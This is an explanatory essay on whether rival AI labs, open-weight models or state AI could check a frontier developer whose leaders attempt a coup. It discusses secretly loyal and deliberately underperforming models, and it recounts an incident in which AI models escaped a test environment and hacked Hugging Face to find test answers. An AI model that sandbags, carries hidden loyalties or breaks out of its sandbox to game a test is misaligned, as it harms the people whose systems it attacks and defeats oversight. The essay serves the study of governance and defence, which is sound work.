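# Rival AI developers and government AI as counterweights to one rogue lab

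## What a counterweight to a rogue AI developer would have to do

A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It becomes a rogue developer if its leaders use its models to seize power unlawfully, or to keep power they have no right to. A contract dispute with a government does not make a developer rogue. Writers on AI governance have asked what a state could do about a rogue developer. One common answer is that the state could use AI of similar strength from another source to detect, resist or defeat the offender. AI used this way is a counterweight.

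In one hypothetical case, a company's leaders hold an unreleased model stronger than any the state can buy. A departing engineer tells officials that three executives have taken sole control of it. The officials cannot test the model and do not know what it can do, and their agencies use older models from the same company for much of their daily work.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Her sources feared losing control of the models, and nothing in her reporting suggests that executives at either company are plotting anything. But a government would have trouble telling whether a company was withholding its best model for safety or to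 seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, adds that company leaders could hide how capable their internal models are, for instance by instructing a model to underperform on tests.

### Why the state's monopoly on force may not settle the matter

The state has police and soldiers, and the company does not. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, argues that the nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force and that conflict with AI companies over it is inevitable. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that companies concentrate the specialised chips AI runs on in data centres, which a government could easily monitor and secure. In June 2026, US export controls kept Anthropic's model Fable 5 offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware's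 *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. This is good evidence that the state can restrain a company that obeys it, but weak evidence that it could restrain one that has decided not to.

The reply seems right as long as officials know whom to stop and can stop them without using the suspect's own AI. Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, argues that the second condition could stop holding. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, software developers already need AI to find and patch flaws as fast as AI can discover them. Auditors may come to need AI to catch AI-run fraud, and police may need it to counter intelligent drones. If one company's AI then pulled far ahead of everyone else's, the state might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Cotra uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to stand for whichever AI is ahead. If that AI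 were loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would have double agents throughout. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

Soldiers could still cut the power to a data centre, but someone would have to give the order. That person would need evidence good enough to justify the order, and would have to send it over networks that the suspect's model may have penetrated. Cutting the power might also switch off the government's own tools. A counterweight would be most useful in these circumstances.

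A counterweight would not have to depend on the suspected lab's AI if comparable AI existed elsewhere, so people who worry about this dependence tend to suggest other suppliers. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several independent providers, and suggests that systems from projects of similar capability could monitor one another. Cotra lists keeping several companies equally capable as one possible answer, but a closer race leaves each company less slack for safety work, and nobody knows how to keep them that way. She prefers making companies sell whatever models they use internally and train those models to obey the law over the company.

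### Three sources and three jobs

What a state can get from another supplier depends on how AI models are stored and run. To train a model, a developer runs a very large computation, typically for weeks or months on many thousands of chips, that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. After training, the weights can be stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model to answer requests. Running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the chips that training took, but running a hundred thousand copies at once takes far more. Most customers of the leading companies never hold the weights. They send requests to the company's machines, and the company decides which ones to answer.

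A state could look for its counterweight in three places.

- Rival frontier developers have the strongest alternatives. The state needs their consent, or some legal means of compelling it, and if it uses the rival's hosted service it also depends on the rival's machines and usage rules.
- Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. No company can withdraw a copy that the state already has. The state must find the chips, and has to make do with whatever strength the developers chose to give away.
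- A government program would train a model, or at least keep one, under the state's own control. That removes the dependence on a supplier, provided that the state began long before it needed the result.

The jobs a state might want AI to do are not equally hard. One is auditing the suspect's models, above all for a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition deliberately trained into a model to make it serve one person or group. Forethought warns that auditors whose own AI is weaker than the suspect's may miss a secret loyalty. It also argues that they need the model's internals, its training data and preferably the training code. Even a very capable rival model is of limited use here if the suspect refuses access, and at present access requires the suspect's consent. The White House finalized a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House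 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had not yet published it.

A counterweight would also have to defend networks and institutions, which AI can already help do on a large scale. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations got access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and had used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations. This work keeps some of its value even if the defender's model later falls behind, because fixed flaws stay fixed. But Anthropic set the terms of access, and a state could hardly count on the same arrangement if the company with the best defensive model were the suspect.

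The hardest job is matching the rogue developer's planning and research. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company's AI automates its own development and then invents years' worth of new technology in months. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a widely held expectation that leading projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. To match such an opponent, the state would need AI systems comparable in skill and number, and therefore a great many chips.

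### The steps that must all succeed

Wherever the model comes from and whatever its job, officials must notice the threat, obtain the model, have the computing power to run it, and connect it to the institutions that need it. The model must also be capable enough for the job.

There is one well-documented case of a defender doing all of this in a hurry, though the cause was an accident and not an attempt to gain power. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the defence. AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The security team then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models hosted by their developers, but the models' safety filters blocked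 the work because the logs contained real attack code. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

Hugging Face completed every step, though it had trouble with the second. It had spare machines, staff who could feed in the logs directly, and a task, reading logs after the fact, that did not require the world's strongest model. A state facing a rogue developer could not assume it would have any of these advantages.

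Even then, Hugging Face did not know whose AI it had been fighting. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and Hugging Face's announcement to 16 July. According to the chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison), OpenAI connected the breach to its own models only on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. It told the public the next day. One of the models involved was an internal-only prototype. OpenAI took eleven days from the start of the attack to make the connection, even though nobody there is known to have been hiding anything. Leaders who meant to hide the attack would presumably not have contacted Hugging Face at all.

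Because the steps form a chain, moderate confidence in each gives rather little confidence in the whole. If each of the five had an 80% chance of success and the chances were independent, all five would succeed about 33% of the time. (They probably aren't independent: a government that had prepared well for one step would likely have prepared for the others.)

### The timing condition

The steps also have to finish in time. Engineers who protect nuclear sites have long worked on this problem. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a training presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, calls the governing principle "timely detection". Guards must respond in less time than the intruder still needs after first being detected. The presentation shows that guards can arrive too late because the alarm comes late, the barriers delay the intruder too little, or the guards are slow.

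The same reasoning carries over to a counterweight. The delays for noticing the threat, obtaining a model and deploying it, plus any catching up that the model still needs, must total less than the time the rogue developer needs to act:

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{obtain}} + T_{\text{deploy}} + T_{\text{catch-up}} < T_{\text{act}}$$

$T_{\text{act}}$ runs from the start of the attempt to the point where the state can no longer reverse it. Deployment covers finding the chips and connecting the model to the agencies that will use it. The catch-up term is the further time before the state's model is good enough for the job, or zero if it already is. Subtracting $T_{\text{notice}}$ from both sides gives Aragon's version.

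Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaders need 180 days. Officials notice on day 100, take 30 days to obtain a rival's model and 45 to deploy it, so the state is ready on day 175, five days early. If the model also needs 30 days to catch up, the state is ready on day 205, which is too late. If officials had signed the contract and installed the model beforehand, obtaining it would take no time and deploying it 5 days, so the state would be ready on day 135 even with the 30 days of catching up. But this preparation doesn't help if officials notice only on day 180.

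Noticing may well be the largest term in the inequality. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) found 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time in a public database of security breaches. Discovery took 198 days on average, and victims discovered only about a third of the breaches within 60 days. In the few cases that also recorded how long the thieves took to remove the data, they had generally finished before anyone noticed. These were ordinary break-ins from 2016 or earlier, without AI on either side, so the 198 days should not be used as an estimate here. The order of events is more transferable, since one would expect theft to finish before discovery whenever the attacker can hide.

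Quick detection does not guarantee a timely response. Farhang and Grossklags open with the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in 2014 and told ground control about it. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss air force escort because the air force did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

The time the rogue developer needs in this inequality can change. Well-defended networks would lengthen it, and leaders who realised that officials had detected them might hurry. A state could also satisfy the inequality and still lose, because a timely response can fail. Aragon treats interrupting an intruder and neutralising him as separate tasks, and calls neutralisation very difficult to measure.

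### Lead time and capability gap

How much catching up a state's model needs depends on how far ahead the rogue developer is, which can be measured in two ways. Lead time is how many months earlier the leader reached a given level of capability than the follower did. The capability gap is how much more the leader's AI can do than the follower's on the same day. While progress is steady, either one can serve as a rough measure of the other, but when progress accelerates, the capability gap can grow even if the lead time stays the same.

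Suppose a follower retraces the leader's path exactly three months behind, and capability is measured in months of progress at the recent normal pace. At month 0, the leader's AI begins to speed up its own research, and the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast as normal (a speed-up factor of 10). The follower reaches the same point at month 3 and speeds up by the same factor.

| Calendar month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Lead time (months) | Capability gap (months of normal progress) |
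|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

The lead stays at three months, but the gap grows from three months' worth of progress to two and a half years' worth. Cotra describes this effect in Planned Obsolescence, where she writes that the same gap in calendar time could become a much larger gap in capability. The factor of ten and the assumption that the follower keeps exactly to the leader's path are only illustrative.

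In this example, the follower reaches a fixed standard, such as being able to find the flaws in a particular piece of software, three months after the leader does. But it never matches the leader's research, because that research keeps advancing.

A state that can use only released models is further behind a rogue developer than a rival developer is. If the rogue developer's internal model is three months ahead of the rival's, and the rival releases its models four months after it first has them, the state is seven months behind. If the rival gives the state its unreleased model, the gap shrinks to three months.

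## The case that rivals, open models and the state would check a rogue developer

Many people who write about AI expect that no single developer will ever overpower everyone else. They think AI improves in small steps, so the runner-up is never too far behind to catch up. They also think that discoveries soon spread between companies, and that a government would step in long before any company became more powerful than the state. If they are right, a state facing a rogue developer could get help from rival developers and would still be strong enough to act.

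Most of these writers were asking whether an AI project could conquer the world, whether the United States should race China, or what the Pentagon may demand of a supplier. Their arguments apply only in part to a company that tries to seize its own country's government, because such a company is easier to reach in some ways and harder in others.

### Could one project outgrow the world?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated the future of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which various people invented gears, steam engines and railways over many decades, and each invention gave others a starting point for the next. Yudkowsky expected the change to be extremely fast once researchers were building human-like AIs.

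Hanson's view rested partly on the idea that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom: Whose Predictions Were Better?* quotes a post in which he agreed with Douglas Lenat on this and praised Cyc, Lenat's project to write down knowledge for computers by hand. Hanson also agreed that researchers should stop starting from scratch and work together on larger bodies of knowledge. If AI had advanced that way, no team could have got far alone. Instead, developers train their models on huge amounts of existing text, which a company can do without anyone's cooperation. But several companies have done it at once, which looks closer to what Hanson described than to one project leaving the rest behind.

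How fast AI improves is a separate question from how many developers share in the improvement, though people often conflate the two. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed with an argument he had often heard. According to that argument, sudden jumps in technology are very rare and one project could hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, so progress would spread among many projects through trade and theft. The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

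*Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book by Katja Grace (2014), includes an argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its size. Such a group usually sells or leases its technology anyway, because technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

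A thousandfold gain would make the team worth a trillion dollars of ordinary spending, which Christiano noted was still less than the world's militaries spent. A 10,000-fold gain would make it worth ten trillion, a modest fraction of the world's output. But AI companies have grown a great deal since 2014, and one with $100 billion to spend would need only a hundredfold gain to reach ten trillion.

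One commenter on Grace's guide objected that a rogue developer wouldn't have to outproduce the world, because controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies, could be enough, and it could steal what it did not make. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's. He accepted that very fast gains in capability would probably bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he considered such gains unlikely.

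Small groups have sometimes beaten very large ones. Another commenter cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others answered that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit allies too. Presumably a company's leaders could as well, and they might look for them in the army or the government. They would have a far smaller technological lead than the Spanish had, but they would be starting from inside the state.

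The assumption about selling seems to be the weakest part of Christiano's argument when the argument is applied to a coup. A company that wants revenue has good reason to sell its best model, but leaders who want power may prefer to keep it and give up the revenue.

### How long past leads lasted

Grace reports that Bostrom looked at earlier technology races and found that the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The atomic bomb falls towards the long end of that range. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union its first on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later.

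Bostrom argues that whether a lead of this length is harmless depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A follower six months behind is still a serious competitor if the takeoff lasts ten years, but probably isn't if it lasts six weeks. So his historical figures support the optimists only if the takeoff is slow.

The United States did not dominate the world during its four years of nuclear monopoly. Commenters on Grace's guide disagreed about whether it could have. One thought that dropping a few bombs on Soviet cities and rapidly producing more might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace made the point most relevant to a rogue developer, which is that even if the United States could have dominated the world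 this way, any small group involved in the work would have found it hard to do so.

The people who designed the atomic bomb did not command the aircraft that would drop it. This is a reason for optimism about a domestic AI company, which has no army either. But the bomb's designers could not use it without the state's help, whereas a developer can run its model on machines it owns or rents.

### A follower who is only slightly behind

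*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives perhaps the most careful version of the argument from gradual progress. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would give an AI's owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including those just one step behind. People who want their country to race seem to imagine that some step would. If today's best AI is at level 1 and will lead to level 2, then level 3, and so on, level 30 might be enough to dominate an opponent at level 15, but an opponent only slightly behind could still resist.

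They also doubt that better AI would quickly turn into military strength. They cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, and argue that strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, which limits how fast anyone could build these weapons. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, as Brundage and Werner argue, advancing the frontier is also harder than catching up with it.

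This argument is about rival states, and for them it is quite persuasive. A great power has its own army, its own AI industry and perhaps nuclear weapons, and a rival with a slightly better model would have to overcome all of these. A government facing a rogue company in its own country also has an army, but the follower at level 29 is likely to be another company, whose AI doesn't help the state until the state has obtained it and put it to use.

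Seizing one government is also a smaller task than dominating the world. The point about drones favors the state if the developer would have to build its own drones. It is much weaker if the armed forces already run their drones on the developer's model, the kind of dependence Cotra warned about.

How many levels a lead is worth depends on the pace of progress. If each level takes two months of normal progress, a three-month lead is worth one or two levels. In the earlier example, where the same lead grew into thirty months' worth of progress, it would be worth fifteen, the gap between level 30 and level 15. Progress that is gradual overall can also be abrupt for a particular job. For example, an auditor's AI could miss a secret loyalty that an AI one level higher would find.

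Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems very rapidly improve AI, could open a large gap between the leader and its rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought which holds that once AI does most AI research, any gap can only grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no human group would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a country not to race, but it does little to reassure a state that wants a counterweight to a rogue company, because the state would then have to deal with an uncontrolled AI instead.

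### How leads leak away

A follower can save a lot of work by copying the leader. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the United States and China should not give up safety rules for a lead in AI, because AI knowledge spreads too quickly for a lead to last. This is partly because repeating what someone has already done gets cheaper. Abiri puts the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

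AI developers also have trouble keeping secrets. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and outsiders soon built many other models from it. A breach at OpenAI that year exposed internal details of its AI development. Knowledge also spreads when staff change jobs, and Abiri cites a finding that a third of workers with AI skills and one to five years' experience had done so in the previous year. He points out that contracts and trade secret law can protect particular secrets, but people take their general know-how with them.

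Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two more ways to catch up. One is distillation, in which a developer sends a competitor's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The other is stealing the weights. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means that a company could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They think reaching level four would take much longer than a few months. A thief would still need the skill to run the model and improve it.

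Leakage of this kind comes from ordinary competition, and a company preparing a coup could stop some of it. Rivals can distill a model only if they can query it, so the company could prevent distillation by keeping the model internal. It could also stop publishing research. Preventing employees from leaving would be harder, and they might bring rivals a warning as well as their know-how. But a rival would still have to turn that know-how into a trained model, which could take months. And if AI systems were doing most of the company's research, the employees who left might not understand the latest improvements well enough to pass them on.

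Falling training costs help a state mainly with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed. A developer that matched GPT-3 cheaply in 2022 was still two years behind the leader.

When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the theft of AI models, they mostly have other countries' spies in mind. If a foreign power stole an American company's best model, the company would no longer be the only one to have it, but the American government still wouldn't have a copy.

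If the government's own agents took the weights instead, the government would have a model as strong as the suspect's. But a secret loyalty is stored in the weights, so the government's copy might be loyal to the people the government was fighting. Even a copy with no secret loyalty might take time to use. A commenter on Grace's guide asked why a government with access to a leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another replied that the code might be written for different computing resources, and that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach would not win.

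### Governments as players

People in AI often picture the future as a contest between companies and give too little weight to governments. Some researchers join a company because they trust it and want it to win. But to keep the world safe after winning, the company would have to stop everyone else from building AI irresponsibly, which would mean gaining control over every government. Governments seem unlikely to allow that, especially from a company that openly threatens the state.

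The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models gave supporters of this view some evidence. Gruber (2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thought that unless Anthropic accepted a subservient position, the US government would either destroy the company or remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) lists quieter forms of government pressure. The federal government controls permits for the power generation that new data centres need, and it enforces antitrust law. It also has contracts with the big technology companies that Anthropic relies on for chips and funding, and could make those contracts conditional on dropping Anthropic.

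Bostrom considered government intervention in 2014. According to Grace, he thought large powers that expected an intelligence explosion might want to monitor the projects involved or take control of them. Very large projects would be easy to watch, while a small one designed to be secret could be hard to trace. One commenter added that a government would find it easier to take over the most successful projects than to ban them all. Today's frontier developers, with their enormous data centres, are among the projects that Bostrom thought would be easy to watch.

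A state can also do more to a domestic company than to a foreign power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a country about to be left behind might sabotage a rival's AI program or fire missiles at its data centres, risking nuclear war. A government could start with a court order against a company on its own soil, and if that worked, it might not need a counterweight.

But Bostrom thought that officials might not notice the danger, for instance if firms and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous. The state would also have to act together. Gruber complains that Congress was absent throughout the Anthropic dispute. If a president or a few generals sided with a rogue company's leaders, some of the state's power would support the coup. The Anthropic dispute, like the export controls on Fable 5, tested the state's power only against a company that stayed within the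 law.

The state might also force a reluctant rival developer to help check a rogue lab. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the Pentagon compel companies to do things. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* names its use as one of the threats people understood the Pentagon to be making.

### The argument from several competing labs

Some commentators on the dispute argued that the government had no need to force Anthropic to comply, because it could buy from another company. *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, describes the basic disagreement as normal business, in which companies decide whether to meet the Pentagon's requirements and at what price, and the Pentagon decides whose products to buy. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with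 three other labs, and that one had already accepted "all lawful use" of its models at any level of classification.

Patel made this argument most fully. He thought the Pentagon was entitled to turn Anthropic down, since no military can let a contractor hold a kill switch on technology it relies on, but he objected to the threat to destroy the company. Thompson had compared AI to nuclear weapons and argued that if a private company had developed those, the United States would have had an incentive to destroy that company. Patel answered that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like industrialisation than a bomb, and that Anthropic is not the only company able to build it, so the government could have signed a voluntary contract with one of "half a dozen" competitors.

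So Patel was defending a company against the state, and did not claim that rival labs would protect the state from one. He worried that substitutes would be too easy to find. He expected that even if the three leading companies all refused to help with mass surveillance, many others would be able to train a model as good as the current best within twelve months, and one of them would agree to help.

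The same abundance would help a state that has to replace a rogue developer's AI, though whether it would be enough depends on the job. A model a year behind the frontier can label footage from surveillance cameras, which was Patel's example, but it might be no use against an opponent whose AI plans better. To face such an opponent, the state would probably have to turn to the other leading companies, and by Patel's count there would be only two.

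Patel expects AI to be "very multipolar", with many competitive companies at each layer of the supply chain, and he calls this his main disagreement with people who think AI is too powerful to leave in private hands. But he agrees that it would be unacceptable for a private company to be the only entity able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers, with a lead so large that it might take over the world.

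## The case that a counterweight would fail unless arranged in advance

In 2026 Ajeya Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence that one private company could get far enough ahead to take over the world, even though several companies are almost level today. Patel did not expect this to happen. If Cotra is right, a state that waits for an emergency to look for a counterweight may find that none of the many other AIs available is strong enough.

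### How a close race could end with one supplier

Cotra starts from the dependence described earlier, in which people come to need AI to guard against AI. She thinks this could go well beyond patching software. If AI could write propaganda that convinced people of almost anything, they might need other AI to filter what reached them. Every military might also come to depend entirely on AI for protection from other countries' AI-run forces.

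At present this dependence would do limited harm, because a government that stopped trusting one developer could switch to another without losing much capability. Cotra says that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years.

Around the time AI becomes as good as people at AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large capability gap. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the company in front at that point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Other companies' AI and ordinary institutions might then be no defence against it, and the state would have to rely on the suspected company's own model for protection.

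The company could get ahead through ordinary competition, and its leaders might think of abusing the lead only once they have it. In that case, officials would have no wrongdoing to respond to while the other suppliers were still close behind.

Needing AI to stop an attacker does not clearly mean needing AI as good as the attacker's. Police in slower cars can still catch a fast one with radios and roadblocks, and a state has courts, soldiers and control over the power supply. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on the gap in AI capability becoming enormous, which she says depends heavily on how fast AI research speeds up. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a similar distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She thinks a company could secretly build a robot army and take over only after a very large intelligence explosion, but a head of state could fill the army with personally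 loyal AI without such an explosion, even with several competing suppliers.

### Fewer projects, and fewer people inside them

Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden had already written *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought in April 2025. They reached much the same conclusion as Cotra, but fast research was only one of their reasons. They expected the number of frontier developers to fall, and fewer people inside each one to have access to its best models. There were already few leading developers, and only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test for AI models.

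Rising costs could shrink the field of rival developers further. The cost of developing a frontier model was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. High training costs, combined with the low cost of serving each extra customer, tend to favour a single large supplier. Faster progress could also let the first company to automate AI research leave the rest behind. Davidson put the chance at 40% that better software alone would bring three years of progress in the first four months after automation. A government could also merge the projects, to pool their chips or to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. A congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

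Many employees at the companies can currently use unreleased models, including versions with few safety restrictions. As the models became more dangerous, leaders could restrict this access and exempt themselves, perhaps arguing that monitoring slowed them down. They could also replace their researchers with AI. Researchers need the best models to do their jobs, but once AI did those jobs, perhaps only a handful of executives would still have access. In the hypothetical case at the start, officials learned of the danger from a departing engineer, but a company that had automated its research might have no such engineer.

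Outsiders also have to wait for each model. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it when Forethought published four months later. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos internally since 24 February and had not released it to the public four months later. The US government had meanwhile delayed Anthropic's Fable with export controls and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. There may have been good reasons for each delay, but the government caused some of them, widening a gap between labs and outsiders that it might one day have to close quickly.

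A company with a large enough lead could use it to stay ahead. Forethought suggests that the company might buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. Sabotage would be risky, but successful companies buy chips and lobby all the time, so neither would give officials much warning.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that some trends point the other way. The models with the highest training costs came from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty since then. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. Thieves may put more effort into stealing weights as models improve, and higher profits may attract new companies. The three authors consider these reasons weaker overall than the reasons for their own view.

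The number of companies a year or two behind the leading AI developers could keep growing while the number at the front shrinks. Forethought reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Suppose the best model costs $1 billion to train today, that figure rises 2.5-fold a year, and the price of computing stays the same. In a year, a follower could match today's model for about $330 million, but the new best model would cost $2.5 billion. After two years, the figures would be about $110 million and $6.25 billion. More followers would help a state with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as searching old logs, but not with matching a rogue developer's research.

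### Selling the models that companies use themselves

Forethought wants safeguards in place before AI can give real help with a coup. A powerful leader might remove some of them, but that could mean fighting other powerful people who benefited from them. Many leaders might also consider a coup only if they happened to be able to carry one out, so a safeguard could work by keeping them from ever having that ability.

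Cotra would require a company to put any model it uses internally on sale to anyone. Officials could then find out what the leading AI can do, and no company could keep a superhuman weapons designer to itself. Rivals could also buy the model and use it to speed up their own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further for models that can automate all or nearly all AI research, and would have companies release them before using them for any research.

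*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a 2026 essay, proposes a narrower rule to keep rivals close. Whenever a company started using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at other AI companies use it too. Suppose Anthropic has the best model for coding and Google DeepMind is ahead in science. Today Anthropic could use its coding model to build a better science model than DeepMind's. Under the rule, DeepMind could use the same coding model, add scientific data that Anthropic lacks, and stay ahead. Companies currently do the opposite. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before launching GPT-5.

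Even if a rule required the developer to sell access to its model, customers would depend on the developer's machines, so a rogue developer could cut off the government on the day of the coup. It could also run far more copies of the model than its customers could afford. The rule would probably help mainly before a coup, by keeping rivals' own models good enough to be worth turning to.

Cotra says that a third party would have to verify compliance, since a company could sell a weakened copy of the model its staff use or set an absurd price. The internal transparency essay considers these problems solvable, but says that the US government lacks the technical capacity to verify rules about internal models. The law doesn't yet help much. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules in 2025 focused on AI that companies offer to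 outsiders, which could let internal models escape oversight. The FRONTIER Act, a bill thezvi describes in *AI #179 Part 2*, would make companies report risks from internal use but would not make them sell the model.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) shows how hard outside checking is even when companies cooperate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent four leading developers a questionnaire for a public report on the risk of losing control of AI. Each question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors. Testers with no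 relationship to the developers often fare worse. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that companies often deny them full access to models and training data.

### Models that put the law above the company

Cotra would also make companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A developer would write this rule into the model's specification, the document that describes how the model should behave, and train the model to follow it. If the chief executive asked the model to break into a ministry's network, it would refuse. Hadshar supports a similar idea, law-following AI, for the government's own systems. O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI proposed it.

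An executive who disliked the refusal could order a more obedient version, so Cotra wants internal controls that would make this hard to do in secret. Forethought suggests having different teams write the specification, produce the training data and train the model, and having more than one person review every piece of code. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places, so that any later tampering would show. The company would have to ensure that even its most senior executives could not bypass these controls.

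Independent auditors would check the result, and they would need extensive access. In one experiment that Forethought cites, a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams with its training data found it. If a company refused to open its files, its own staff could do the deeper audit, but that is a weak check when the company's leaders are the suspects. Forethought also mentions letting auditors question an AI system that can read the confidential data but cannot leak it.

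The main objection is that the law is a poor guide when it matters most. Training a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and people could give the model false reports about events. In response, Forethought proposes prohibiting particular acts by name, having several independent groups test the model in many scenarios, and keeping logs that reviewers can search for suspicious patterns.

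Even a model that passed all these tests might only refuse to take part. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson said that plotters who secretly controlled 10% of a country's military AI could succeed if the other 90% did nothing. A model that refuses whenever the law is unclear would not help either the plotters or the people resisting them. Law-abiding models would make a coup less likely, but a state facing one would still need a counterweight that would act against it.

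### Giving several bodies access

Forethought's general rule is that no actor should have sole use of a dangerous capability. How widely to share it depends on what the AI can do.

| What the AI is good at | Who should have access | What this would help prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work | A secret build-up of weapons |
| Hacking | At first, only people securing critical systems, under close watch | Hackers seizing military AI |
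| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors | Secret loyalties that nobody else can find |
| Strategy | The public where possible, otherwise board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | One group outmanoeuvring everyone else |

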